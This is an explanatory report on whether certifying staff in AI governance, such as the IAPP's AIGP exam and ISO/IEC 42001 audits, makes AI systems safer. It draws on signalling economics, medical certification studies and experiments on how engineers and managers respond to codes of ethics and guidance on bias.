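# Does certifying staff in AI governance change how risky AI systems are built?

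## What AI governance certificates are and how they could make a system safer

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures an organisation uses to decide how to build, buy and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI governance certificate records that a person or organisation has met a set of requirements in that field. Certificates are part of a wider market in AI assurance, which involves measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the UK market at more than 524 companies and about £1 billion of economic value in 2024.

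Sellers of certificates offer buyers a better reputation and lower risk. IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, a web page promoting the engineering association's own course and credential, promises credibility with regulators, partners and customers. It also says that teams with such training tend to "identify risks during development rather than after deployment", but gives no data to support this. A company can find out fairly easily whether a certificate wins it customers, but it is much harder to establish whether the certificate makes an AI system safer, because many things have to happen between a person passing an exam and a system becoming less dangerous.

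### Courses, certificates and attestations

A company that calls its AI work "certified" may mean that its staff took a course, that they hold personal certificates, that the company itself holds a certificate, or that somebody signed an attestation.

A certificate from a course run by an employer, a university or a training firm may show only that the holder attended. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* separates certificates of attendance from assessment-based certificates, which go only to people who show that they have mastered what the course taught. The standard for mastery can be low. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reports that Finland's civic education course Elements of AI gives a certificate to anyone who completes 90% of the exercises and scores at least 50% on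 the questions attempted. By 2021, more than 500,000 people had signed up for the course, which was not designed as professional training.

A personal certificate goes to an individual who passes an exam or assessment set by an outside body. For professional certificates, the exam is usually separate from any particular course, so candidates can learn the material anywhere. Examples are the AIGP, which IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes as a credential for AI governance professionals, and the AAIR, which ISACA's *Who AAIR Is For and When It's the Right Credential* says is for people who already work in risk management. The issuer verifies what candidates know on the day of the exam but does not monitor how they apply it at work.

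Buyers also have little information to help them tell a good personal certificate from a poor one. In 2025 the UK government found that the quality of existing AI assurance certificates was difficult to judge, and noted that none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Britain has since launched a consortium to build an AI assurance profession, but techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) still describes a professional certification scheme as a future step.

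An organisational certificate is an auditor's statement that a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures, meets a standard. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. ISO says the standard requires an organisation to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systematically, and to keep monitoring and improving how it manages them.

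The audit has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, the auditor typically spends one or two days on the system's design and documents, then one to three weeks interviewing staff and observing the procedures in operation. The auditor works for an outside firm, which a national body may accredit. Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), received its certificate from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits (Anthropic, 2025).

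Such an audit is more thorough than an exam, but it assesses the organisation as a whole. The resulting certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) also distinguishes auditing a management system from evaluating the AI it governs. ISO/IEC's (2025) rules for certifiers require the certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

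A certificate's scope can also be narrow. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version, and tells business customers who want their own certificate to engage an assessor for their own controls. Microsoft is the developer, the organisation that builds the system, and the customer is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. The developer's certificate does not cover what the deployer does.

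The European Commission's Joint Research Centre observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the EU's AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. A company could protect itself very well from lawsuits without making the people its AI affects any safer. The Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly treats ISO/IEC 42001 as not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires.

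An attestation is a signed statement, by a person or a company, that something meets certain requirements. Standards bodies use the word more broadly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) counts a certificate as an attestation by an independent party and calls a statement about one's own work a declaration. In company practice, an attestation is usually a declaration. For example, an executive can sign a statement that the company tests its models before release even if no outsider has checked. The signature alone verifies very little, so its value depends on what happens to the signer if the statement is false. Cihon and colleagues rate self-certification low on accuracy for this reason, and add that legal liability can reduce the problem but comes too late if the first accident is a catastrophe.

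A certificate can also cover an AI system itself. Malta's government launched one in the summer of 2020, with an outside auditor checking each system for a specific use. Nobody had applied by May 2021, when Cihon and colleagues wrote about it.

### Five links from a certificate to a safer system

For a personal certificate to reduce the risk of an AI system, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Presence: a certified person is there when somebody makes a risky decision.
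2. Knowledge: that person knows something relevant to it.
3. Use: they bring up what they know.
4. Response: the team acts on it.
5. Risk: the change makes the system less dangerous.

Organisational certificates and attestations affect other steps on this path, without teaching anyone anything. A management system can require a review before release, which improves presence, or require managers to answer objections in writing, which improves response. An executive who must sign for a system has a reason to listen to warnings about it.

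The benefit of certification can shrink quickly at each step between having certified staff and changing a decision. In an invented example, a company makes 100 risky decisions in a year, and certified staff are present for 40 of them. They know the relevant point in half of those cases (20) and raise it in half of the 20 (10). The team heeds them in half of the 10, so five decisions change.

Even five overstates what the certificate did, since staff without it are not ignorant. Suppose the same people, uncertified, would have known the point in 30% of the 40 cases, and that they would have spoken up and won the argument just as often. Then three decisions would have changed anyway, and the certificate's effect is two:

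100 × 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.30) × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2

This assumes that every changed decision lowers the risk. If only half of them do, the effect is one decision in a hundred.

The same arithmetic can show which link is worth improving. Each change in the table below doubles the certificate's effect.

| Invented company | Decisions changed, staff certified | Decisions changed, same staff uncertified | Effect of the certificate |
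|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Staff present at 80 decisions, not 40 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Certified staff know the point in 70% of cases, not 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Staff raise every point they know | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Team heeds every point raised | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Exam designers should focus on knowledge. The gap between what certified and uncertified staff know is the smallest number in the calculation, so adding 20 percentage points to it does as much for the certificate as adding 50 to use or response.

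The company, by contrast, wants as many bad decisions caught as possible, whoever catches them, and a better response to objections helps all staff, certified or not. In this example, uncertified staff change six decisions if the team acts on every objection, while certified staff change five if it acts on half. A company that certifies nobody but acts on every objection therefore does better than one that certifies everyone concerned but still acts on only half of their objections. Other numbers could reverse this result, and nobody knows the real ones. Whatever the numbers, if any link is zero, the whole product is zero, so no exam can help a team that never acts on objections.

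### Why certified staff can look better than their certificates

Several mechanisms complicate the comparison between certified and uncertified staff, and they act on different links.

Training transfer means that people apply what they learned in training to their jobs and keep doing so over time. For example, an engineer who learns on a course to check whether a dataset leaves out older patients still runs that check on a new project six months later. The course can't make a system safer if the engineer remembers the check but doesn't run it.

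Signalling means using a credential to show an ability that others cannot see, whether or not earning the credential raised that ability. For example, a job applicant who has tested models for bias for years may take an exam because an employer cannot judge that experience from a CV. The exam teaches the applicant nothing, but it may still do some good. If the certificate leads managers to heed its holders in 60% of cases instead of 50%, the invented company gains 0.6 of a decision, even though the certificate added no knowledge. But deferring to holders who know no more than their colleagues also does harm if managers listen to those colleagues less as a result.

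A selection effect is a difference between certified and uncertified people that existed before certification. Suppose the staff who volunteered for the exam already read about AI accidents in their spare time, and would have known the relevant point in 45% of cases without certification, compared with 30% for their colleagues. A researcher who compares the two groups afterwards will still credit the certificate with changing two decisions, although its true effect is half a decision.

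Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, have found that certified firms are more likely to have real environmental practices in place, and that firms with those practices perform better environmentally. Cihon and colleagues take this as a sign that well-designed certificates can change what companies do. They also report that firms with higher revenues tend to adopt standards more substantively because they can afford to, so some of the correlation may reflect money the firms already had rather than the certificate.

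Box-ticking means meeting a requirement on paper without changing daily work, as when a team completes its risk assessment form the week after its managers have settled the launch date. Organisation scholars call this decoupling, and Cihon and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. In the first, the certificate is inaccurate because the holder does not meet the criteria. In the second, the holder meets every criterion, but the criteria do not serve the goal, as would happen with an honest, demanding exam on the wrong subjects.

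On both counts the paper rates certificates for individuals low, the only one of its four categories to do so badly. It argues that methods for making AI fair or safe change fast, so knowledge of them goes out of date, and that technical knowledge without moral standards does not guarantee good conduct. These ratings deserve limited weight because they are judgments based on seven programmes, only two of which certified individuals: Elements of AI and a two-day executive course at Queen's University in Canada that had not yet run. Neither resembles a professional exam with continuing education requirements, which is roughly the remedy the paper suggests. The paper also recommends ethics training for developers as one of the few criteria likely to stay useful as the technology changes.

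### What companies measure, and what nobody has measured

Companies that train staff in responsible AI can easily measure how many people finished the course, how they scored on the quiz and whether they liked it. The completion rate shows only how many people reached the last page. Quiz scores indicate what people knew that day, but without a test beforehand they cannot show how much the course taught them. Satisfaction surveys record whether people liked the course, but they may like it and still never apply what they learned.

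None of these figures measures whether staff use their training, how teams respond or how risky the systems are, because the company collects them before the trained person has faced a decision. Suppose two copies of the invented company have the same completion rate, quiz scores and survey results, but the team heeds half of the objections in the first and none in the second. The certificate changes two decisions a year in the first company and none in the second, yet their training departments would submit identical reports. To tell the companies apart, somebody would have to record which objections staff raised, which decisions changed as a result, and what the systems then did in use.

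One web search and one search of a preprint archive in December 2026 found no study that measures whether certified staff build safer AI systems. These searches were limited, so such a study may exist. There are unlikely to be many, because researchers in this field rarely run controlled experiments. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners and found two that did.

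The evidence therefore comes from separate studies, most of them outside AI, that each test one or two of the steps between training and a safer system. Tests on engineers can show whether instruction changes what they know or choose. Studies of phishing training in a hospital system can show whether staff use what they learned, since the employer can see who clicks on a fake email weeks later. Studies of training for surgical teams come closest to measuring the final effect on safety, because hospitals record patient deaths.

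## The AIGP exam: what it tests and what it tells an employer

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, or AIGP, is a personal certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit association that also certifies privacy specialists. The IAPP began offering AIGP training in 2023 and announced the exam in March 2024 (IAPP, 2024). The AIGP handbook sets no prerequisites, so a candidate who has never worked with AI can register (IAPP, 2024). In 2024, a first attempt cost $649 for IAPP members and $799 for everyone else. The IAPP advises at least 30 hours of study.

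### Format, pass mark and renewal

Candidates have two and three-quarter hours, plus an optional 15-minute break, to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. Only 85 count towards the score, according to the exam's web page, IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. In 2024, about 30% of the questions were about case studies, which describe problems a company might face when building or using a model.

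The pass mark is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, but this does not mean 60% of answers must be correct. A board of experts decides how many correct answers are enough to pass, using trial runs and statistical analysis of the questions, and IAPP sets that number equal to a score of 300 (IAPP, 2025). In a hypothetical example from IAPP's general candidate handbook, a candidate who answers 50 of 75 scored questions correctly gets 300, and one who answers all 75 correctly gets 500.

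The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited four of the IAPP's privacy credentials under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The AIGP was not accredited as of September 2025, though the IAPP says it follows the same policies. Accreditation would give employers an outside check on how the IAPP runs the exam, but it would not show whether holders build safer systems.

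A certificate lasts two years. To keep it, a holder pays a fee, which membership covers, and earns 20 continuing education credits. In 2024 the IAPP required those credits over the full two years, but its February 2026 study guide describes them as an annual requirement. Under the 2024 rules, an hour of podcasts earned one credit, up to 12 a term, and 40 pages of reading earned one, up to five. Practical work such as auditing a system or red-teaming it (attacking it to find its weaknesses) earned up to seven. A holder could therefore renew without doing any governance work, for example with 12 hours of podcasts and eight hours at a conference.

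The AIGP therefore has only a mild form of the continuing education that Cihon and colleagues recommended. The association changes about 10% to 15% of its exam content every year, but a holder who keeps renewing never has to answer the new questions.

### How much of the exam concerns design

The IAPP calls its list of examinable topics the body of knowledge. In February 2025 it condensed the list from seven domains to four, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. The version in force since February 2026 keeps the four:

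| Domain | Topics |
|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | What AI is and why it needs governance; what the organisation expects; policies for the whole life of a system |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | Privacy law; other existing law; AI-specific law; industry standards and tools |
| Governing development | Designing and building; training and test data; release, monitoring and maintenance |
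| Governing deployment and use | Risks that bear on the decision to deploy; assessing the system; governing its use |

Four of the AIGP's 13 topics cover law and standards. Six cover decisions about a particular system, and one of those six is about designing and building it. These counts are only a rough guide to the exam's content because the IAPP sets a separate range for the number of questions in each domain, but they suggest that the AIGP is more than a law exam. The IAPP did expand the legal content in the 2026 revision, widening the topic on AI-specific law to cover statutes other than the EU's AI Act.

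The IAPP's published sample questions are mostly about definitions. In one, candidates pick the main purpose of an AI impact assessment from four options: the return on investment, the potential benefits and harms, the computing power needed, or the design components. Most people could answer that from the phrase "impact assessment" alone. In another, more technical question, candidates choose three of five measures to track once a model is in use. The options include data drift (a change over time in the data a model receives), and candidates get no credit for a partly correct answer. Three samples are too few to judge the whole exam, and the case studies may well be harder.

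Even a hard multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so candidates only have to recognise it. At work, they have to come up with the options themselves. Suppose a team plans to train a model for hospital emergency departments on one hospital's records, because those records are ready. A certified colleague has to notice that the patients elsewhere are older, say so, and persuade the team to accept a three-week delay. Studying for the AIGP may well help the colleague notice the problem, since training data is one of the exam's 13 topics. But the exam tests only knowledge, which is one of the five links between a certificate and a safer system.

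Candidates also sign a code of conduct before they start. They promise to act with courtesy, honesty and integrity, to take on only work they are competent to do, to keep learning, and to follow the association's policies. The code in the IAPP handbook does not mention any duty to the people an AI system affects or require certification holders to object to an unsafe release.

### What employers hear, and how many people hold it

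The IAPP says in its study guide that the AIGP shows "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", and on the exam's web page that it shows a person "can ensure safety and trust" in how an organisation develops and deploys AI. An exam can support the first claim, but the second is about what happens inside companies, where holders may have no power to ensure safety or trust. The IAPP offers no evidence for this second claim.

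Employers' publicity can exaggerate what the credential means even further. In *Brandy Worden and Frederick Bingham Gain Preeminent Artificial Intelligence Governance Certifications*, the law firm Kasowitz told clients that the credential demonstrates "advanced proficiency", although the exam is introductory.

It is also unclear which job the certificate qualifies somebody for. In September 2026 the association's head of AI governance sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* describes the research behind the list, which drew on four years of surveys and on job advertisements from January to July 2026, and found that organisations spread this work over many roles. The association hopes to match the roles to education later but considers the market too immature for now. An employer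 filling a technical post and one filling a legal post will therefore see the same AIGP certificate on an application.

The IAPP's public totals do not show how many people hold the AIGP. IAPP's *About* lists 100,000 certifications across all its credentials, with no separate figure for the AIGP. *AI governance professionals*, by Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, reports that more than 4,000 people had signed up for the AIGP training course by March 2024 and that the IAPP later sold its 10,000th course, but people can buy the course without passing the exam. The news site AlgeriaTech puts the number of holders at fewer than 4,000 worldwide, which is plausible given the training sales, but the IAPP's totals neither confirm nor contradict it.

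Two other organisations plan to launch competing credentials. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, already sells AI credentials in audit, security management and risk. It plans to add one in AI governance in early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). ISC2, a cybersecurity certification body, expects to launch an AI security certificate at about the same time and was looking for 3,000 volunteers to try out the exam (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*).

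ISACA's existing credentials differ from the AIGP mainly in whom they admit. Candidates for the risk credential must have proven experience in IT risk or advisory work and already hold one of 25 certificates, according to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals to govern, assess and manage*. ISACA at first limited the audit credential to people who held one of three established auditing or accounting qualifications, but has since changed the rule. Security managers qualify with either a CISM or a CISSP certificate, according to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*.

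IEEE certifies individuals in AI ethics and has also worked on a quality mark for AI systems. The programme for systems was still under development when Cihon and colleagues reviewed it in 2021. Developers would earn the mark for a system by following IEEE's checklist on transparency, accountability and bias.

### Why a certificate can be worth buying even if it teaches nothing

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, helps explain why ISACA's entry rules matter. In Spence's model, employers cannot see who is able, but a qualification is easier for able people to earn than for others, counting study time, failed attempts and fees. If the difference is large enough, the qualification correctly sorts people by ability.

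Suppose that an able hire is worth $12,000 more to a company than a weaker one, and that employers pay certificate holders $12,000 extra. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Able candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay premium for holders | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of earning the certificate | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$9,000 | −$3,000 |
| Cost once preparation courses exist | $3,000 | $5,000 |
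| Gain once preparation courses exist | +$9,000 | +$7,000 |

At first only able candidates take the exam, because the others would lose $3,000 by taking it. Employers who pay the premium get able staff, so they keep paying it. The exam signals ability at any premium between $3,000 and $15,000.

Then a training firm starts selling a course that drills people for the exam without making them better at the job. The cost of passing falls to $5,000 for weaker candidates, and everyone takes the exam. If half the candidates are able, the average certificate holder is now worth only $6,000 more than a weaker hire, and the premium should fall to about that. Weaker candidates still gain $1,000. Nobody drops out, because employers would take a missing certificate as a bad sign. Everyone pays for the exam, but the certificate no longer helps employers tell able applicants from weaker ones.

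At the AIGP's actual fees, this could easily happen. If study time is worth $100 an hour, an able nonmember who studies for 30 hours and passes the first time faces a total cost of $3,799, including the $799 fee. For a weaker candidate who studies for 90 hours and passes on the third attempt, with two retakes at $625 each, the total is $11,049. That is nearly three times as much but still less than a $12,000 premium, so certification is worthwhile for the weaker candidate too. The IAPP requires a wait of only seven days between attempts.

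The actual salary premium is unknown. IAPP's *Certification* tells candidates that a certificate will "increase your earning potential", and *IAPP certifications*, a page about the privacy credentials from the training firm Infosec Institute, repeats an IAPP survey figure of 13% to 27%. That figure may be largely a selection effect, since people who collect certificates may already be more senior or more ambitious than their colleagues. But if candidates believe it, the certificate becomes a weaker signal, because very few people would be put off by a 30-hour syllabus when 13% of a $100,000 salary is $13,000 every year. ISACA requires experience and an earlier certificate, which are harder to get around with a weekend course. This probably makes its credentials better signals to employers, even if its exams are no better.

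Even if the certificate perfectly identified the better applicants, it might not change how anyone works. Suppose two companies each hire one of two applicants, one who would catch five dangerous flaws a year and one who would catch three. Without a certificate, the companies choose at random. With a certificate, the first company pays more to hire the applicant who catches five, and its managers may well conclude that certification made their AI safer. But together the two companies still catch eight flaws a year, as they would have without the exam. The total harm falls only if the better applicant goes where flaws do more damage, such as to a company that makes medical software rather than one that recommends films.

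### The case for certifying people anyway

The most developed argument for certification, from Cihon and colleagues, is that it gives outsiders information they otherwise lack. A customer may detect bias in a system after many uses, but cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested it. This makes it hard to choose a good supplier and to check afterwards that the supplier does what it promised. They argue that a trustworthy certificate helps with both, and gives insiders a reason to behave well because they "get credit for it if they do and get caught if they do not".

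Personal certificates are better at showing that someone has met a standard than at catching holders who fall short. A small company with no AI expertise can learn from an AIGP pass that an applicant has met a standard set by people who know the field, which it could not learn from an interview. To make a certificate change behaviour, Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failure. In 2024 the IAPP listed three grounds for revoking an AIGP, two for unpaid fees and one for missing credits. Its general handbook adds cheating and mentions revocation for misconduct. The IAPP does not ask employers how a holder's systems turned out.

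Cihon and colleagues expect ethics training to stay useful longer than technical criteria because people will have to deal with problems that nobody can yet predict. Someone who has absorbed sound values should handle these better than someone who has memorised old rules. This argument assumes that teaching ethics has some effect on conduct, which researchers could test using the US investment adviser exam. The argument supports the AIGP only in part, because ethics is not one of the AIGP exam's four domains, and Cihon and colleagues doubt that anyone can readily test moral character.

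Hadley (2022) was more cautious. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* compared nine policies and rated the potential impact of licensing or certifying AI developers as medium. It gave a high rating only to audits before release and accountability after release. Hadley thought that certification could standardise skills and make it easier to hold individuals responsible, but that developers work under commercial pressure they have little power to change, and that an AI accident is rarely one person's fault. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of the literature, not on experiments.

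Hadley also expected few developers to volunteer, and there was precedent for this. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, although the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, called the idea premature. A national body for engineering exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it in five sittings. 10,000 AIGP courses have been sold, but that may not disprove Hadley's forecast. The IAPP aims the certificate at lawyers, compliance staff and risk managers as well as data scientists, and the buyers may mainly be people whose job is governance. If so, the engineers who choose the training data are no more likely to be certified than before.

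Hadley suggests that government agencies could require a certificate before anyone deploys a particular technology. Developers of high-risk tools such as facial recognition for the police would be natural candidates. A company would then need a certified person to release the system, which would give that person some bargaining power. The exam would do more for safety under this rule than it does as a line on a CV, provided that the certified person may refuse to approve a release. That right would mean little if the company could replace them with a more compliant certificate holder.

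### Do certified practitioners get better results?

Researchers can study whether certification is linked to better results in medicine, because hospitals record what happens to patients. Norcini, Lipner and Kimball (2002), in *Certifying examination performance and patient outcomes following acute myocardial infarction*, compared doctors treating heart attacks in Pennsylvania. Patients were less likely to die if their doctors had board certification, a specialist credential that requires an exam. They adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, but such a comparison cannot rule out that better doctors were more likely to become certified.

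Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) made a better comparison in *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs*. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine stopped granting certificates for life and made new holders renew every ten years. The study followed 956 doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew, and 974 certified in 1989, who did not. Because the year of certification determined who had to renew, differences in ability or ambition should largely cancel out. Hospital admissions that good routine care might have prevented rose by almost the same amount among both groups' patients. Costs grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to renew, by $167 a year per patient, or 2.5% of the average.

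This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes renewal alone will keep AI governance staff effective, since the doctors had to do more than earn 20 credits from podcasts and conferences. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the first certificate, because both groups of doctors had one.

The IAPP could test its exam more fairly by following candidates who narrowly pass or fail at their first attempt. Those who score 292 and 308 are nearly alike, but only the second group is certified that day. Recording which objections both groups raised at work over a few years, and what their employers did about them, could separate the effect of holding the certificate from the kind of person who earns it. Retakes would blur the comparison because some candidates who failed would later be certified, and the study would miss the effect of whatever both groups learned while preparing. A second study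 could measure the effect of that learning by comparing people whose employers randomly offered them a place on the course this year with those offered one next year.

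## Tests on software and AI engineers, and 161 studies of AI staff at work

Experiments on engineers have mostly tested much smaller interventions than a certificate course, such as a code of ethics or a short guide to correcting biased data. They are still some of the best evidence on whether instruction changes what engineers decide and build. Researchers chose at random who received the instruction, so a difference in results between the groups is unlikely to come from differences that already existed between the engineers.

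### A code of ethics at the moment of decision

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which called Texas's licences for software engineers premature, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

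Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas, called vignettes, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers took most of the dilemmas from questions that programmers had posted online. They favoured those on which a trial group had disagreed, because people don't need a code when the choice is obvious.

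Two vignettes resembled real scandals. In one, a developer can take company data home, as an engineer did before the legal dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber. The other resembled Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The table shows how many participants chose the worse option.

| Choice | Students with the code | Students without it | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it |
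|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy company data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Build software that cheats a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. 40% of the professionals were willing to build the cheating software, although 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

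With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers would usually have missed a shift of 15 percentage points on a single vignette. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to that message. Still, a large effect would probably have shown up on at least one vignette. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect.

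A vignette can show whether a rule changes a person's stated choice, but it leaves out much of what makes the choice hard at work. The vignette identifies the problem and reduces it to two options, and refusing has no consequences. People may therefore be more willing to refuse in a vignette than in front of a manager with a launch date. A code might also help engineers notice problems, an effect this design could not detect. Spending a few minutes with a code is also very different from studying for 30 hours for the AIGP. The result is more relevant to the code of conduct that AIGP candidates sign before the exam, and it gives little reason to expect that signing it changes later decisions.

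Knowing about real scandals might work better. When the researchers asked students afterwards about news stories, 19 mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them had agreed to build the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had agreed. McNamara and colleagues suggest that it helps developers to connect their own decisions with scandals like this one. But the researchers didn't control which students knew about Dieselgate, and those who follow such news may be more conscientious anyway. Only one professional mentioned it, so the researchers could not check the pattern among professionals.

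A message about personal responsibility may also do more than a list of rules. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, had 263 US programmers read either that people steer technology and are responsible for its effects, or that technology develops on its own and programmers can do little about it. Those who read the first message stated stronger intentions to correct bias in AI. The difference came from programmers who were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups, while the rest intended to correct bias whichever message they read. Because the experiment compared two opposing messages, some of the difference may come from the second one discouraging people. Programmers who intend to correct bias also may not end up doing so.

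### What engineers built with better data, a reminder or a guide

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) examined finished algorithms. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information in a job application. An employer might use such a program to screen applicants. Each engineer's program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, about 8.2 million predictions in total.

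Roughly 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. They were mostly beginners, with a median of eight months' work experience, though 31% had worked as software engineers at a well-known company. Another 60 engineers were freelancers, with an average of almost four years' work experience.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) preregistered plan, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. An engineer who trusted this data would build a program that underrated women.

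| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias; better data made the most difference |
| Biased | A reminder that the data might be biased | Better accuracy, but little of the gain came from less bias |
| Biased | The reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

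Cowgill and colleagues measured bias by comparing the programs' predictions with people's real scores, and by giving each program pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's gender. If a program predicts 270 points for a man and 262 for a woman with the same education and work history, the eight-point gap can only come from gender.

The result for the reminder needs some statistics. Prediction error has two parts: bias, which is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance, which is how widely they scatter around their own average. Suppose a woman's real score is 270, and five engineers' programs predict 230, 240, 260, 280 and 290. The average is 260, so the programs underrate her by 10 points. After a reminder the engineers work more carefully, and their programs predict 250, 255, 260, 265 and 270. The average squared error falls by three-quarters:

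Without the reminder: 10² + 520 = 620

With the reminder: 10² + 50 = 150

The predictions are now much more accurate, but they still underrate her by 10 points on average. Similarly, the reminder in the experiment seems to have made engineers more careful in general without showing them how to remove the bias it warned about.

The guide did explain how to do that, and the engineers who understood it built less biased programs. But most engineers did not follow the advice, which resulted in worse programs than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

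Such a guide helps on balance only if enough people understand it. In an invented example, programs are off by 10 points with the reminder alone, by 4 points if the engineer also understands the guide, and by 13 points if the engineer gets the guide but doesn't understand it. The guide then reduces the average error only if more than a third of the engineers understand it. This is a fairly good argument for requiring courses with exams, because an exam on the same technique could at least identify those who did not understand it, which an employer can't do by just emailing everyone a guide.

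However, the engineers who understood the guide may have been more capable to begin with, since the researchers controlled only who received it. If so, a course that brings the others up to the pass mark might not give them the same results. The four-page summary of the experiment also reports the direction of these effects without their size, so an employer cannot use it to work out whether a course is worth its price.

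About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who received it put in more effort and responded more strongly to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good. Training may also achieve more with good data, since an engineer who knows how to correct a dataset has little reason to try if the records needed to do so don't exist.

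Instruction had a better chance of working in the experiment than it would at most companies. Engineers earned better grades or prizes for accurate predictions about a representative population, so correcting the bias was in their own interest, whereas a company may reward them for finishing on time. Nobody could overrule them either, so an engineer who decided to reweight the data could do it without asking a manager for more time. The experiment therefore tested engineers' knowledge and their use of it under good conditions, but not how a team would respond.

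Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote fairer programs. An exam that tried to select engineers by their attitudes might therefore do little to reduce this kind of bias. However, averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's programs gave more accurate results than averaging those of two men's programs, because two men's programs tended to make the same errors.

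### Managers who read that AI is always biased

In a company, managers often decide whether to pay for better data, or whether to use an AI system at all. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, studied how arguments about bias affect these decisions. They ran two online studies, each with about 500 US adults who had management experience.

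Every manager read two business cases, one about using AI to hire staff and one about using it to approve loans. They learned from each case that the algorithm treated groups unequally. The existing process, in which people made the decisions, was even more unequal. A third of the managers saw the figures for the existing process, a third could click to see them, and a third were not told about them.

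In the first study, some managers also read one of two newspaper-style opinion pieces before judging their second case. One argued that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, and the other argued that algorithms, though biased, can be less biased than people. The remaining managers read neither. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much managers' answers vary.

| What managers saw | Support for adopting the AI | Expected chance of lawsuits or bad publicity |
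|---|---|---|
| An article saying that bias is inescapable | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| An article saying that algorithms can be less biased than people | +0.19 | −0.12 |
| Figures for the existing process | +0.65 | −0.43 |

A fall of 0.28 would move a typical manager from the middle of the range to about the 39th percentile, a modest shift for one article. If the aim was fairness, the shift was in the wrong direction, because the managers were turning down the less unequal option. Fear of legal trouble seems to explain part of the shift. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so a company that goes back to using them may lower its risk of being sued without treating anyone more fairly.

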